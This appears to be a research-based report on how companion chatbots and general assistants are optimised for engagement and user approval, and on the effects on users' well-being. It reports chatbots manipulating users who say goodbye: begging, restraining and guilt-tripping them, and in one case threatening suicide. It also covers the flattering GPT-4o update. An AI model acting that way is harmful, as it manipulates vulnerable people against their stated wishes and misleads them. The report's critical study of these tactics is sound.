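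Meta's reward models also quickly lost accuracy on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 was right about 60.8% of that month's interactive comparisons. On the October, November and December batches, it scored 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3%, which is about chance. On static comparisons, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 55–58%. Each time the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch recovered, reaching 63–67% on interactive comparisons.

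The team attributes the near-chance results to the changing nature of live conversation. Each batch probably contained new situations and replies from a newer language model, and the reward model had learned rules too specific to apply to them. A reversal in annotators' tastes is less likely, because the December reward model correctly predicted 64.4% of September's interactive comparisons, slightly more than the September model did. If annotators had come to dislike what they liked in September, learning their new preferences should have made the model worse at predicting the old ones. However, the model could also have learned to recognise each batch by its style and apply a different rule to each, which would hide a change of taste.

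New versions typically beat their predecessors by small majorities throughout. Before the launch, annotators preferred each new version in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. They still preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o to V7, which won 46.2% of the time. But a slight edge in individual replies can add up over a long conversation, and small-scale A/B tests of V2, V3 and V4 found that users wrote 2–3% more, although the result for V4 was within its margin of error.

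But a slight edge also depends heavily on who is judging. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, warns that when agreement is close to chance, a majority vote reflects the particular annotators sampled rather than a stable consensus. It recommends recording how preferences are distributed, including which kinds of annotator value which qualities, instead of reporting only one win rate. For Meta's characters, that would mean keeping the vote of the annotator who liked the teasing captain and using it when a user seems to want that kind of character.

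## What companion apps say when users leave or are distressed

Chai and Meta could show that people talked longer, but not whether they wanted to. This is easier to judge when users say goodbye, because they have said they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply to goodbyes and how the replies affect people.

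Most users leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, about 12% of users said goodbye before leaving in two and 23% did in the third. Goodbyes were much more common after long conversations, when more than half of users on some apps said one, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The people who talk longest are therefore the most likely to see how a character responds to a goodbye. De Freitas, who works at Harvard Business School, told the Gazette that a goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, which makes it a tempting moment to intervene for a company that earns money from engagement.

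### Six ways to delay a goodbye

The researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, an app focused on mental health and wellness. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot before sending a goodbye, such as a remark that it was time to head out. The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although no human users took part in the conversations.

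| Tactic | Example, paraphrased | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | The character is surprised that the user is going so soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | It lives only for the user and begs them to stay | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | It asks why the user is leaving and where they are going | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | It took a selfie today and offers to show it | 16% |
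| Restraint | It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | It carries on as if the user had not said anything | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

PolyBuzz's characters tried to delay the user in 59% of replies and Talkie's in 57%. The figure was 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish never did it. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The paper's closing discussion gives the figure as "nearly half", which matches neither average.

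The largest category, protesting that the user is leaving early, is also the mildest, and polite hosts often do the same with guests. Begging and restraint are harder to excuse, and together they appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies. Some of those replies may have been in character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.AI the popular ones are often possessive. If a character is described as a jealous prince, for example, blocking the door fits the description. The rates therefore reflect the characters people choose as well as the companies' models.

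### Longer conversations without more enjoyment

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send one of three prepared goodbyes. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. The researchers did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

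In another experiment, 1,137 different people read a goodbye on a fictional app, followed by either one of the same five replies or a neutral one. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table combines the average results of the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Would quit | Would criticise |
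|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14x", refers to the number of messages people sent after Jessie said she had one more thing to say. The multiple is large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added three or four messages and less than a minute and a half of conversation.

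The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and tested whether curiosity, anger, guilt or enjoyment explained the extra conversation. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. The researchers found no measurable role for guilt or enjoyment.

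This kind of analysis is weaker than the experiment, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings. A follow-up with 1,160 people gives more direct evidence about enjoyment. It compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both. It raised average curiosity from 50 to 68 out of 100 after 5 minutes and from 52 to 68 after 15, while average enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 in every group.

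The enjoyment questions covered whether carrying on had seemed likely to be fun, but not whether the extra minute turned out to be fun, so some participants may have been glad they stayed. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they had their own reasons to leave. They had only just met Jessie, and guilt might matter much more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

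### What a continuation label would reward

Two of the researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered one of the manipulative replies. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants were polite, 31% were curious and 15% objected. A few offered to come back later in the day, and others called Jessie creepy or asked if she was threatening them.

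A log would record each of these answers as continued engagement. Under the simplest version of Chai's continuation label, "You're leaving already?" would count as a good reply once the user replied "yes, I need to sleep". The neutral farewell would usually count as a failure. Participants sent an average of 0.23 messages after it, so at least 77% sent none.

This is the clearest case of a continuation signal rising without people liking the conversation more. Chai's reward model also made conversations longer, but the replies may have been better. In this experiment, users had already said goodbye, and random assignment showed that the app's reply caused the extra messages. Those users found the prospect of continuing no more appealing than users who received a neutral farewell did.

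Measuring retention as well might catch some of these tactics. Restraining the user raised people's stated intention to quit by 28 points, and begging raised it by 24. Both also made people more likely to say the company deserved to be sued. Reading one exchange on an imaginary app is very different from deleting a real one, but if people acted on these intentions, clingy characters would do worse in a 30-day retention test.

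Optimising for retention probably wouldn't discourage the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest and didn't detectably worsen their view of the company. A developer who optimised for both session length and retention could therefore end up with a character that tries to keep users by always having something else to tell them, without ever begging them to stay.

In De Freitas's own data, participants rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the company. This suggests a slightly different explanation from the one he gives in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. People who perceive an intent to manipulate them are less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to a later summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). Many people may also not mind hearing one more thing,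 which researchers could test by asking them the next day whether they were glad they had stayed.

### Learned, written or copied

The audit doesn't show where the clingy replies came from, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Training on engagement data may have reinforced such replies. Someone may have written the behaviour into the app's instructions or a character's description. Or the models may have copied it from human writing, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.

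There is some evidence of deliberate design. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI whose interface shows users a plea not to leave the chat. Companies normally choose the wording of an exit screen, so the plea was probably deliberate. A chatbot's replies are harder to trace to a design decision.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions and collected diaries from them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Hiniker concludes that companies design these systems to keep users from leaving. The diaries are good evidence of what the companions wrote, but they can't show why. A suicide threat in particular seems more likely to come from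 fiction, or from training that went further than anyone intended, than from a designer's instructions.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics in the audit, even though it has described its continuation training in more detail than any of the others. This is only weak evidence that training on engagement is not the whole explanation. The researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not use the same reward model as the app, and the other companies may train on engagement without saying so publicly.

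A model can play a character without pressuring users to stay against their wishes. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI companions, includes a test for this kind of pressure. In one of its dialogues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite plays a bartender called Jordan. A customer who has been venting for an hour wants to pay and walk home, and asks Jordan not to talk them into staying. Jordan gets the bill and tells them to get home safe. But the customer had explicitly said what they wanted, and the dialogue is an example of safe behaviour, so it provides little evidence of how often the model would let someone go after an ordinary goodbye.

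Flourish's 200 replies are better evidence that an app can avoid these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues attribute their absence to the app's focus on well-being, which is plausible. But Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its model, instructions and characters, and the audit can't separate the effects of these differences.

The companies could settle much of this themselves. A company could give its reward model two replies to the same goodbye, one that lets the user go and one that doesn't, and see which scores higher. It could also compare the model's replies before and after training on engagement, keeping the instructions and characters the same. Removing the app's instructions would show how much the designers contributed to the replies.

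Outsiders can at least compare characters on the same app. If only characters written as jealous husbands try to keep users from leaving, their descriptions are probably the cause. If a maths tutor does it too, the cause is more likely to be the model or instructions that apply to every character.

The sources can also reinforce each other. A model may have learned to write an occasional clingy goodbye from romance novels. If the app chooses among several candidate replies, as Chai does, a reward model that scores clingy replies higher will make those goodbyes much more common, even though nobody instructed the model to cling.

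### Replies to people in distress

A single test message can show how an app handles a goodbye, but people in distress often talk for much longer, and what helps them may change during the conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how each responds when a user is vulnerable.

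The conversations came from two groups of people. In one, 110 study participants chatted weekly for four weeks with a version of GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions and had minimal instructions. In the other, volunteers donated 553 of their own conversations with Character.AI and Replika. After removing fictional role-play and very short chats, the researchers kept 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika.

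This filtering makes sense for a study of sincere distress, but it removes much of what people use Character.AI for. About a third of the remaining Character.AI conversations were in a group made up mostly of requests for coding help.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the messages. It put each user message into one of five categories: distress with an outside cause, distress without one, a request for help with a personal problem, a strongly held belief, or none of these. It sorted replies into seven:

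- setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere;
- expressing care;
- giving advice;
- asking a follow-up question;
- validating feelings;
- agreeing with a belief;
- anything else, such as small talk.

Gemini agreed with two human judges about as well as they agreed with each other, but it missed around two-thirds of the replies they put in the first category.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

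In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and train a model to earn it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Chu, Wu and colleagues applied it to each chatbot in roughly these steps:

1. They counted what users did next. For example, when a distressed user got a follow-up question, how often was the next message distressed too?
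2. They gave each of the 35 combinations of user message and reply a provisional reward.
3. They calculated a value, Q, for each combination. Q is the reward for that reply plus the rewards expected later in the conversation, with later ones counting for less.
4. They turned these values into predicted behaviour, on the assumption that the chatbot picks high-value replies more often but not always.
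5. They adjusted the rewards until the predictions matched the real conversations as closely as possible.

The fourth step uses this formula, where s is the type of user message and a is the type of reply:

P(reply a, given message s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all seven reply types b

If asking a follow-up question has a Q one point higher than giving advice does, the chatbot will ask a question about 2.7 times as often as it gives advice. If there were only two types of reply, the rule for choosing between them would be the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers use to fit reward models.

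The resulting probabilities are the chatbot's estimated response policy. They are close to what simple counting would give. Overall, the method predicted unseen replies about as well as smoothed frequencies did, and its main advantage was in situations with little data. It doesn't account for anything before the user's latest message. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply was 5 to 18 percentage points better at predicting the next one.

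### Advice, questions and a slow change

All three chatbots mostly gave advice when users asked for help, but they differed more when users described distress. For distress without an outside cause, such as persistent anxiety, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika.

When users were distressed, Replika typically asked a follow-up question, which it did 22 percentage points more often than Character.AI. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its conversations involved 112 different characters. It validated the user's feelings more often than GPT-4.1 did, but it also more often gave a reply that didn't address the distress at all.

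These differences may partly reflect who was talking, since people who donate private chats with a companion differ from people who talk to a research chatbot once a week. GPT-4.1 with minimal instructions may also behave differently from ChatGPT, or from the same model playing a companion.

Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's estimated chance of asking distressed users a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when the distress had no outside cause, and by 6 or 7 points a week when it did. The chatbot also increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere when their distress had no outside cause. A simpler analysis found a statistically clear decline in questions only for distress with an outside cause.

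Chu, Wu and colleagues see the drop in questions as a gradual withdrawal from users who need support. The share of distressed messages stayed about the same, so a change in what users brought up doesn't seem to explain the drop. But the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have had less to ask about problems users had already described. The study didn't test whether asking more questions would have helped.

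The researchers also compared how the chatbots responded to different users. GPT-4.1 asked people with high depression, anxiety and loneliness scores fewer follow-up questions when their distress had an outside cause, while Replika asked them more questions when it had none. Some of the groups were small, and neither result passed the researchers' strictest statistical test, so both would need to be checked in a larger study.

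Replika's questions are especially hard to interpret as evidence of what users prefer, because good listeners ask questions, but questions also keep a conversation going. The study did not measure which replies users preferred or whether they felt better later.

Inverse reinforcement learning can't recover the reward a company used in training, as Chu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and the transcripts reflect the combined effect of the model, its instructions and any safety filters. Replika might ask questions because its training rewarded longer conversations, because its instructions tell it to show interest, or because it learned from dialogues with good listeners. The method could assign the same reward in all three cases.

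## Replika and Character.AI users: is what people prefer good for them?

A company that learned only from satisfied users would still need to know whether those users are better off. *Confiding in AI* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, found no correlation between how much Replika users liked the chatbot and how their well-being changed over three weeks.

### Fifty-two people and 36,027 turns

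The conversations came from a randomised trial that Guingrich and Graziano (2025) describe in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. During the trial, they surveyed participants about loneliness, self-esteem and social life. The thesis covers 52 of the 78 Replika users who finished. Those 52 averaged 33 turns a day each.

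The thesis sorted the messages using 28 codes for what users wrote and 16 for what Replika wrote. If a user calls Replika her closest friend and then says that she herself ruins everything, what she wrote might get one code for how she frames the relationship and another for negative self-talk. The thesis then compared these codes with participants' survey responses.

Users who liked Replika more tended to praise it and treat it as someone close to them. They also criticized themselves more, expressed more distress and kept returning to the same negative thoughts. Worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness were associated with a largely different set of signs of distress. A developer could therefore have learned little from satisfaction scores about who was getting worse, and couldn't have learned why people were satisfied. Distressed people may have liked Replika because it comforted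 them, or people who already liked it may have felt freer to confide in it.

A study of 52 people can't establish much. However many turns each person contributes, they provide only one level of satisfaction to compare with one change in well-being. With 52 such pairs, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.25 more than half the time. The results for individual codes are even less reliable, because comparing 44 codes with four outcomes takes 176 tests, and about nine would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance unless the analysis corrected for this. Participants were also paid to chat, and the researchers had asked them not to share sensitive information. The thesis does make a strong correlation unlikely, which is enough to show that satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring well-being.

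The thesis also ran 32 Replika replies through a safety evaluation based on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its own models. The replies came from days on which a participant had disclosed a crisis. The evaluation reliably caught bad replies to a crisis but was inconsistent on replies to milder distress that could build towards one.

In the full trial, three weeks of Replika did neither much good nor much harm. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference between the Replika group and the word-game group in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group felt a somewhat stronger need for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. After the study ended, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting, some for only a few days, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. This suggests that companion apps don't hook everyone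 who tries them, though people who seek one out may respond differently.

The trial also shows why asking users whether they benefited isn't enough. Participants who found Replika more humanlike were much more likely to believe it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of about 0.7 by the last day. But finding it humanlike had no detectable link with their scores on the social health scale. A user could therefore give Replika a sincere thumbs-up and be wrong about how it had affected her.

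### Character.AI users who want company

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen to use Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026.

Only 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the app. But 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and a language model classified people as seeking emotional or social support in 80% of the donated sessions. Some of this support-seeking was probably part of a fictional story. A user whose wounded knight asks a healer for comfort may just be enjoying the scene.

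The researchers measured well-being as the average of six answers, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. The table shows differences in well-being between users, adjusted for factors such as age and gender. They seem to be in points on a seven-point scale.

| Comparison | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|
| Companionship is the main purpose, rather than something else | −0.48 |
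| Describes the chatbot as a companion, rather than not | −0.32 |
| Single, rather than in a relationship | −0.47 |
| Uses chatbots more heavily, by one standard deviation | +0.27 |
| Has more close friends and relatives, by one standard deviation | +0.49 |

A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. The gap between people who came for companionship and the rest was about as large as the gap between single people and those in relationships. The first gap shrank to 0.22 standard deviations in a model that accounted for how many close friends and relatives people had, but not for how heavily they used chatbots. Some of the original gap may reflect people's social lives rather than the app.

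Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in well-being between companionship users and other users was wider among heavier users. It was wider because heavier users who came for other reasons reported higher well-being, by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of use. Heavier companionship users reported about the same well-being as lighter ones.

The pattern for disclosure is more worrying. Confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being, but among companionship users, each additional standard deviation of willingness to confide in chatbots went with well-being about 0.30 points lower. However, this pattern and the previous one appeared only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main purpose, which left about 130 people, and not when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots.

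Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that people with small social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the study surveyed each person only once, so it can't show how they felt afterwards. It also found no sign that companionship was worse for people with few close ties. Heavier use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among people with the smallest networks. The researchers instead interpret this result as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends, and the data fit both interpretations.

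The survey also doesn't show whether confiding in a character makes people unhappy or unhappiness leads them to confide. A woman who moves to a new city where she knows nobody might tell a character every night how miserable she is. The survey would record her as lonely, confiding and unhappy whether the character was making this worse, helping her through it or having no effect. Half of the well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging, so her loneliness would itself lower her score. The donated chats suggest that many people were already struggling when they confided. Among conversations with high disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

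### A year later

Following the same people over time can help show whether heavy use or low well-being comes first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no detectable direct link with later well-being. But people who were heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users at the second survey, when heavy users reported slightly lower well-being. Combining these two links gives a reduction in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny.

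The researchers also tested whether chatbot use displaces time with people. In the second survey, users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. This is consistent with displacement, but the researchers measured all three at the same time. Someone whose closest friends had just moved away might show the same pattern if they started using a chatbot to fill their empty evenings.

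Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Heavier users and happier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment can't fully make up for so many missing answers.

Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Each additional standard deviation of use at the start nearly doubled the odds of still using it, while coming for companionship made no detectable difference. A company that looked only at retention would therefore have learned who had a strong habit, but not who had come for companionship.

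Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a different 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Its results suggest that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots for company, and that this use may then make them lonelier. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used social media posts to compare people without randomly assigning them to groups. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* summarises their results as short-term comfort with possible harm later, and stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

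### Experiments with ChatGPT

Random assignment keeps differences in who chooses to use a chatbot from skewing the results, as long as researchers assign the thing they want to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

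According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, but these links were also small.

That last result is often the one people remember from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonely people may simply have talked more, which is also a problem with survey evidence.

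### Liking it less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Adding the vector made a version of Meta's Llama model warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings or experiences, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They set the vector's strength at five levels, from −1 to +1.

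In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these models for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation, then answered questions again a month later.

The researchers aimed to separate liking (how much people enjoy something) from wanting (how strongly they are drawn to continue). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he barely enjoys. The table compares the warm models with the cold ones. All rows except the last two use a scale from 0 to 100.

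| Measure | Warm models compared with cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging to talk to | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Still no clear difference |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm models |
| Would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |
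| Emotional health | No clear difference | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health | No clear difference | Measured at the start and end |

Moderate warmth, at a setting of +0.5, had the strongest effects on both liking and wanting. The warmest model put some people off.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged, because people gradually found the warm models less engaging but grew sadder at the prospect of losing them. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their wanting rose. That figure is probably too high, since random variation in answers would put some people in this group even if nothing had changed. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is only moderately stronger evidence. In that comparison, warm models added about one such person for every 23 who used them.

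Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the sadness people often feel when something pleasant ends. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows, but they were concerned that participants felt less understood over time. However, the study set the amount of use, so nobody could show a compulsion by talking for longer than they meant to.

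Warm models improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Their estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal group did about as well as people who had talked to the model only once, so the researchers suspect that they missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

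These experiments tested much lighter use than many companion users report. Participants talked for ten minutes a day, compared with the two-hour average that Character.AI gave, and they did so because researchers paid them. Finding no effect at that level doesn't rule out harm or benefit from much heavier use.

For training, the most useful result is that the warm models' lead shrank. Annotators usually judge a reply the first time they see it, when warmth appeals most. In this trial, a prediction based on the first session would have been right that people would find the warm models more engaging a month later, but would have overestimated the difference by nearly a factor of three.

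### What users would lose

Companion apps can be worth using even if they don't make people healthier. Most people don't expect a detective novel to cure loneliness, and three weeks of word games didn't cure it in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. If someone enjoys an hour of interactive fiction and sleeps well afterwards, the hour had some value, even if a questionnaire shows no benefit a month later.

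Zhang and colleagues' follow-up paper does cite five studies, from 2020 to 2026, suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness, provide emotional support or help users feel heard. A few hours' relief can matter a great deal on a bad night, even if it doesn't last. Many of the Character.AI users in the team's first study also said that chatbots had improved their mood or made them less lonely, though others described excessive use and withdrawal from people.

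Companions may also offer something users can't easily get elsewhere. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2026 survey by Imagining the Digital Future, one person who usually bottles up their feelings said they sometimes open up to their AI. Others found it easier to ask questions without being judged. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant With My Babies* quotes a 54-year-old man who said Replika met a need his wife no longer regularly met. Without a chatbot, people like these may keep quiet rather than have a good conversation with a friend.

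Replika's users showed how much they valued the app in February 2023, when the company stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play, a feature it had advertised and many subscribers had paid for. Partners that users had talked to for months suddenly changed the subject or rejected them. Some users said they felt betrayed or abandoned, as if by a human partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1.

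The protests are better evidence of preference than hours of use, because people had time to think and deliberately asked for the feature back. But they don't show that the feature had been good for them, because people can be distressed by losing something harmful, such as gambling, as well as something good, such as a loving partner. They do show that taking a companion away can cause harm, which a company should consider even if it decides that a feature was a mistake. OpenAI met similar resistance when it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. According to *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), complaints led the company to restore it temporarily.

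Because of the cut-off date, people who joined Replika in the last days of January 2023 could get erotic role-play back, but people who joined a few days later could not. The two groups were probably much alike, so comparing their loneliness and relationships six months later would have come close to an experiment.

Another objection to judging preferences by well-being is that adults are entitled to choose things that don't make them healthier. Weak correlations are a poor reason to overrule them. If a lonely man knows that Replika is software, has considered the alternatives and still wants to spend his evenings with it, others should respect his choice.

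This is a strong argument against banning companion apps for adults, but a weaker one for training models on whatever adults do. Respecting someone's choice means respecting what he decided, and he may have decided to chat for half an hour and go to bed. A model trained to keep him talking would make that decision harder to carry out.

### Two evenings of the same length

The model of inconsistent preferences by Kleinberg and colleagues can also show what a session was worth to the user. Besides q and p, the chances that her reflective side still wants more and that impulse carries her on, it uses v, the value of an item she wants, and W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. Her average net benefit from opening the app is then:

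net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part is what she gains while she still wants to be there. The second is what she loses by staying on afterwards.

In the earlier example, two kinds of session both average 11 items. Suppose each item is an 11-minute stretch of chat. An ordinary stretch of her evening is worth 1, and a stretch of chat she wants is worth 6.

| | Good product | Compulsive product |
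|---|---|---|
| Chance that she still wants more (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stretches she wanted | 10 | 2 |
| Stretches she didn't want | 1 | 9 |
| Total time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Net benefit | 49 | 1 |

She has reason to open both products, but she gets almost nothing from the compulsive one. Banning it would still leave her slightly worse off, whereas making it less compulsive would help her a lot. If p fell from 0.9 to 0.5, her sessions would shrink from 11 stretches to 3 and her net benefit would rise from 1 to 9. That change would fail badly in an A/B test that measured success by session length.

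If p instead rises from 0.90 towards 0.91, her sessions lengthen from 11 stretches to 12, which would look like progress at first, but her benefit falls to zero. Just beyond that point, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why a platform's most active users sometimes suddenly delete their accounts. In the model, the reflective side correctly predicts how each session will go. Real people may not, so they may take longer to quit.

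The model also treats people's desires as fixed, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that using a warm chatbot increases later demand for one. A companion could therefore create part of the preference it satisfies. People also acquire a taste for opera by listening to it, so creating a preference isn't always bad. Whether it is bad here depends on the person.

Companies couldn't reliably tell the two products apart by logging more of the same data, but they could by asking users a few questions. A company could ask a random sample of users, after sessions of different lengths, whether the time was better spent than what they would otherwise have done. Users of the good product in the table would give more favorable answers after longer sessions. Users of the compulsive one would give their most favorable answers after about 45 minutes, and after about two and a half hours they would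 wish they had never started.

It could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. Users of the good product would report that about one stretch in 11 was unwanted, compared with about nine in 11 for users of the compulsive product. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret, because people who avoid an app have no time on it to regret. But the answers would show how far to trust session length as a measure of what users want.

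Both surveys still rely on users' judgement, which can differ from measured effects, as Guingrich and Graziano found. Kleinberg and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using social media, and some of those people seemed happier as a result. Researchers could run a similar trial with willing, heavy Character.AI users, paying a random half to stop for two months and supporting anyone who struggled. They could then compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends. The trial would need to last well beyond the first weeks, when people might miss their characters whether or not the characters had been good for them. At the end, the researchers could ask the people who had stopped whether they wanted to go back.

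## General assistants trained on users' approval

People also ask general assistants for comfort and personal advice, and some developers train these assistants on users' ratings and reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

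### The GPT-4o update

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as complimenting them.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and included newer data.

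OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gave each reward, but an invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering one. The existing rewards score the candid reply 1 point higher, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher.

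OpenAI was more confident about the cause in its first account than in its second. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became sycophantic "as a result". Its longer account, on May 2, was more careful:

| Claim | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Fact |
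| No test required for release tracked sycophancy | Fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | Belief |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
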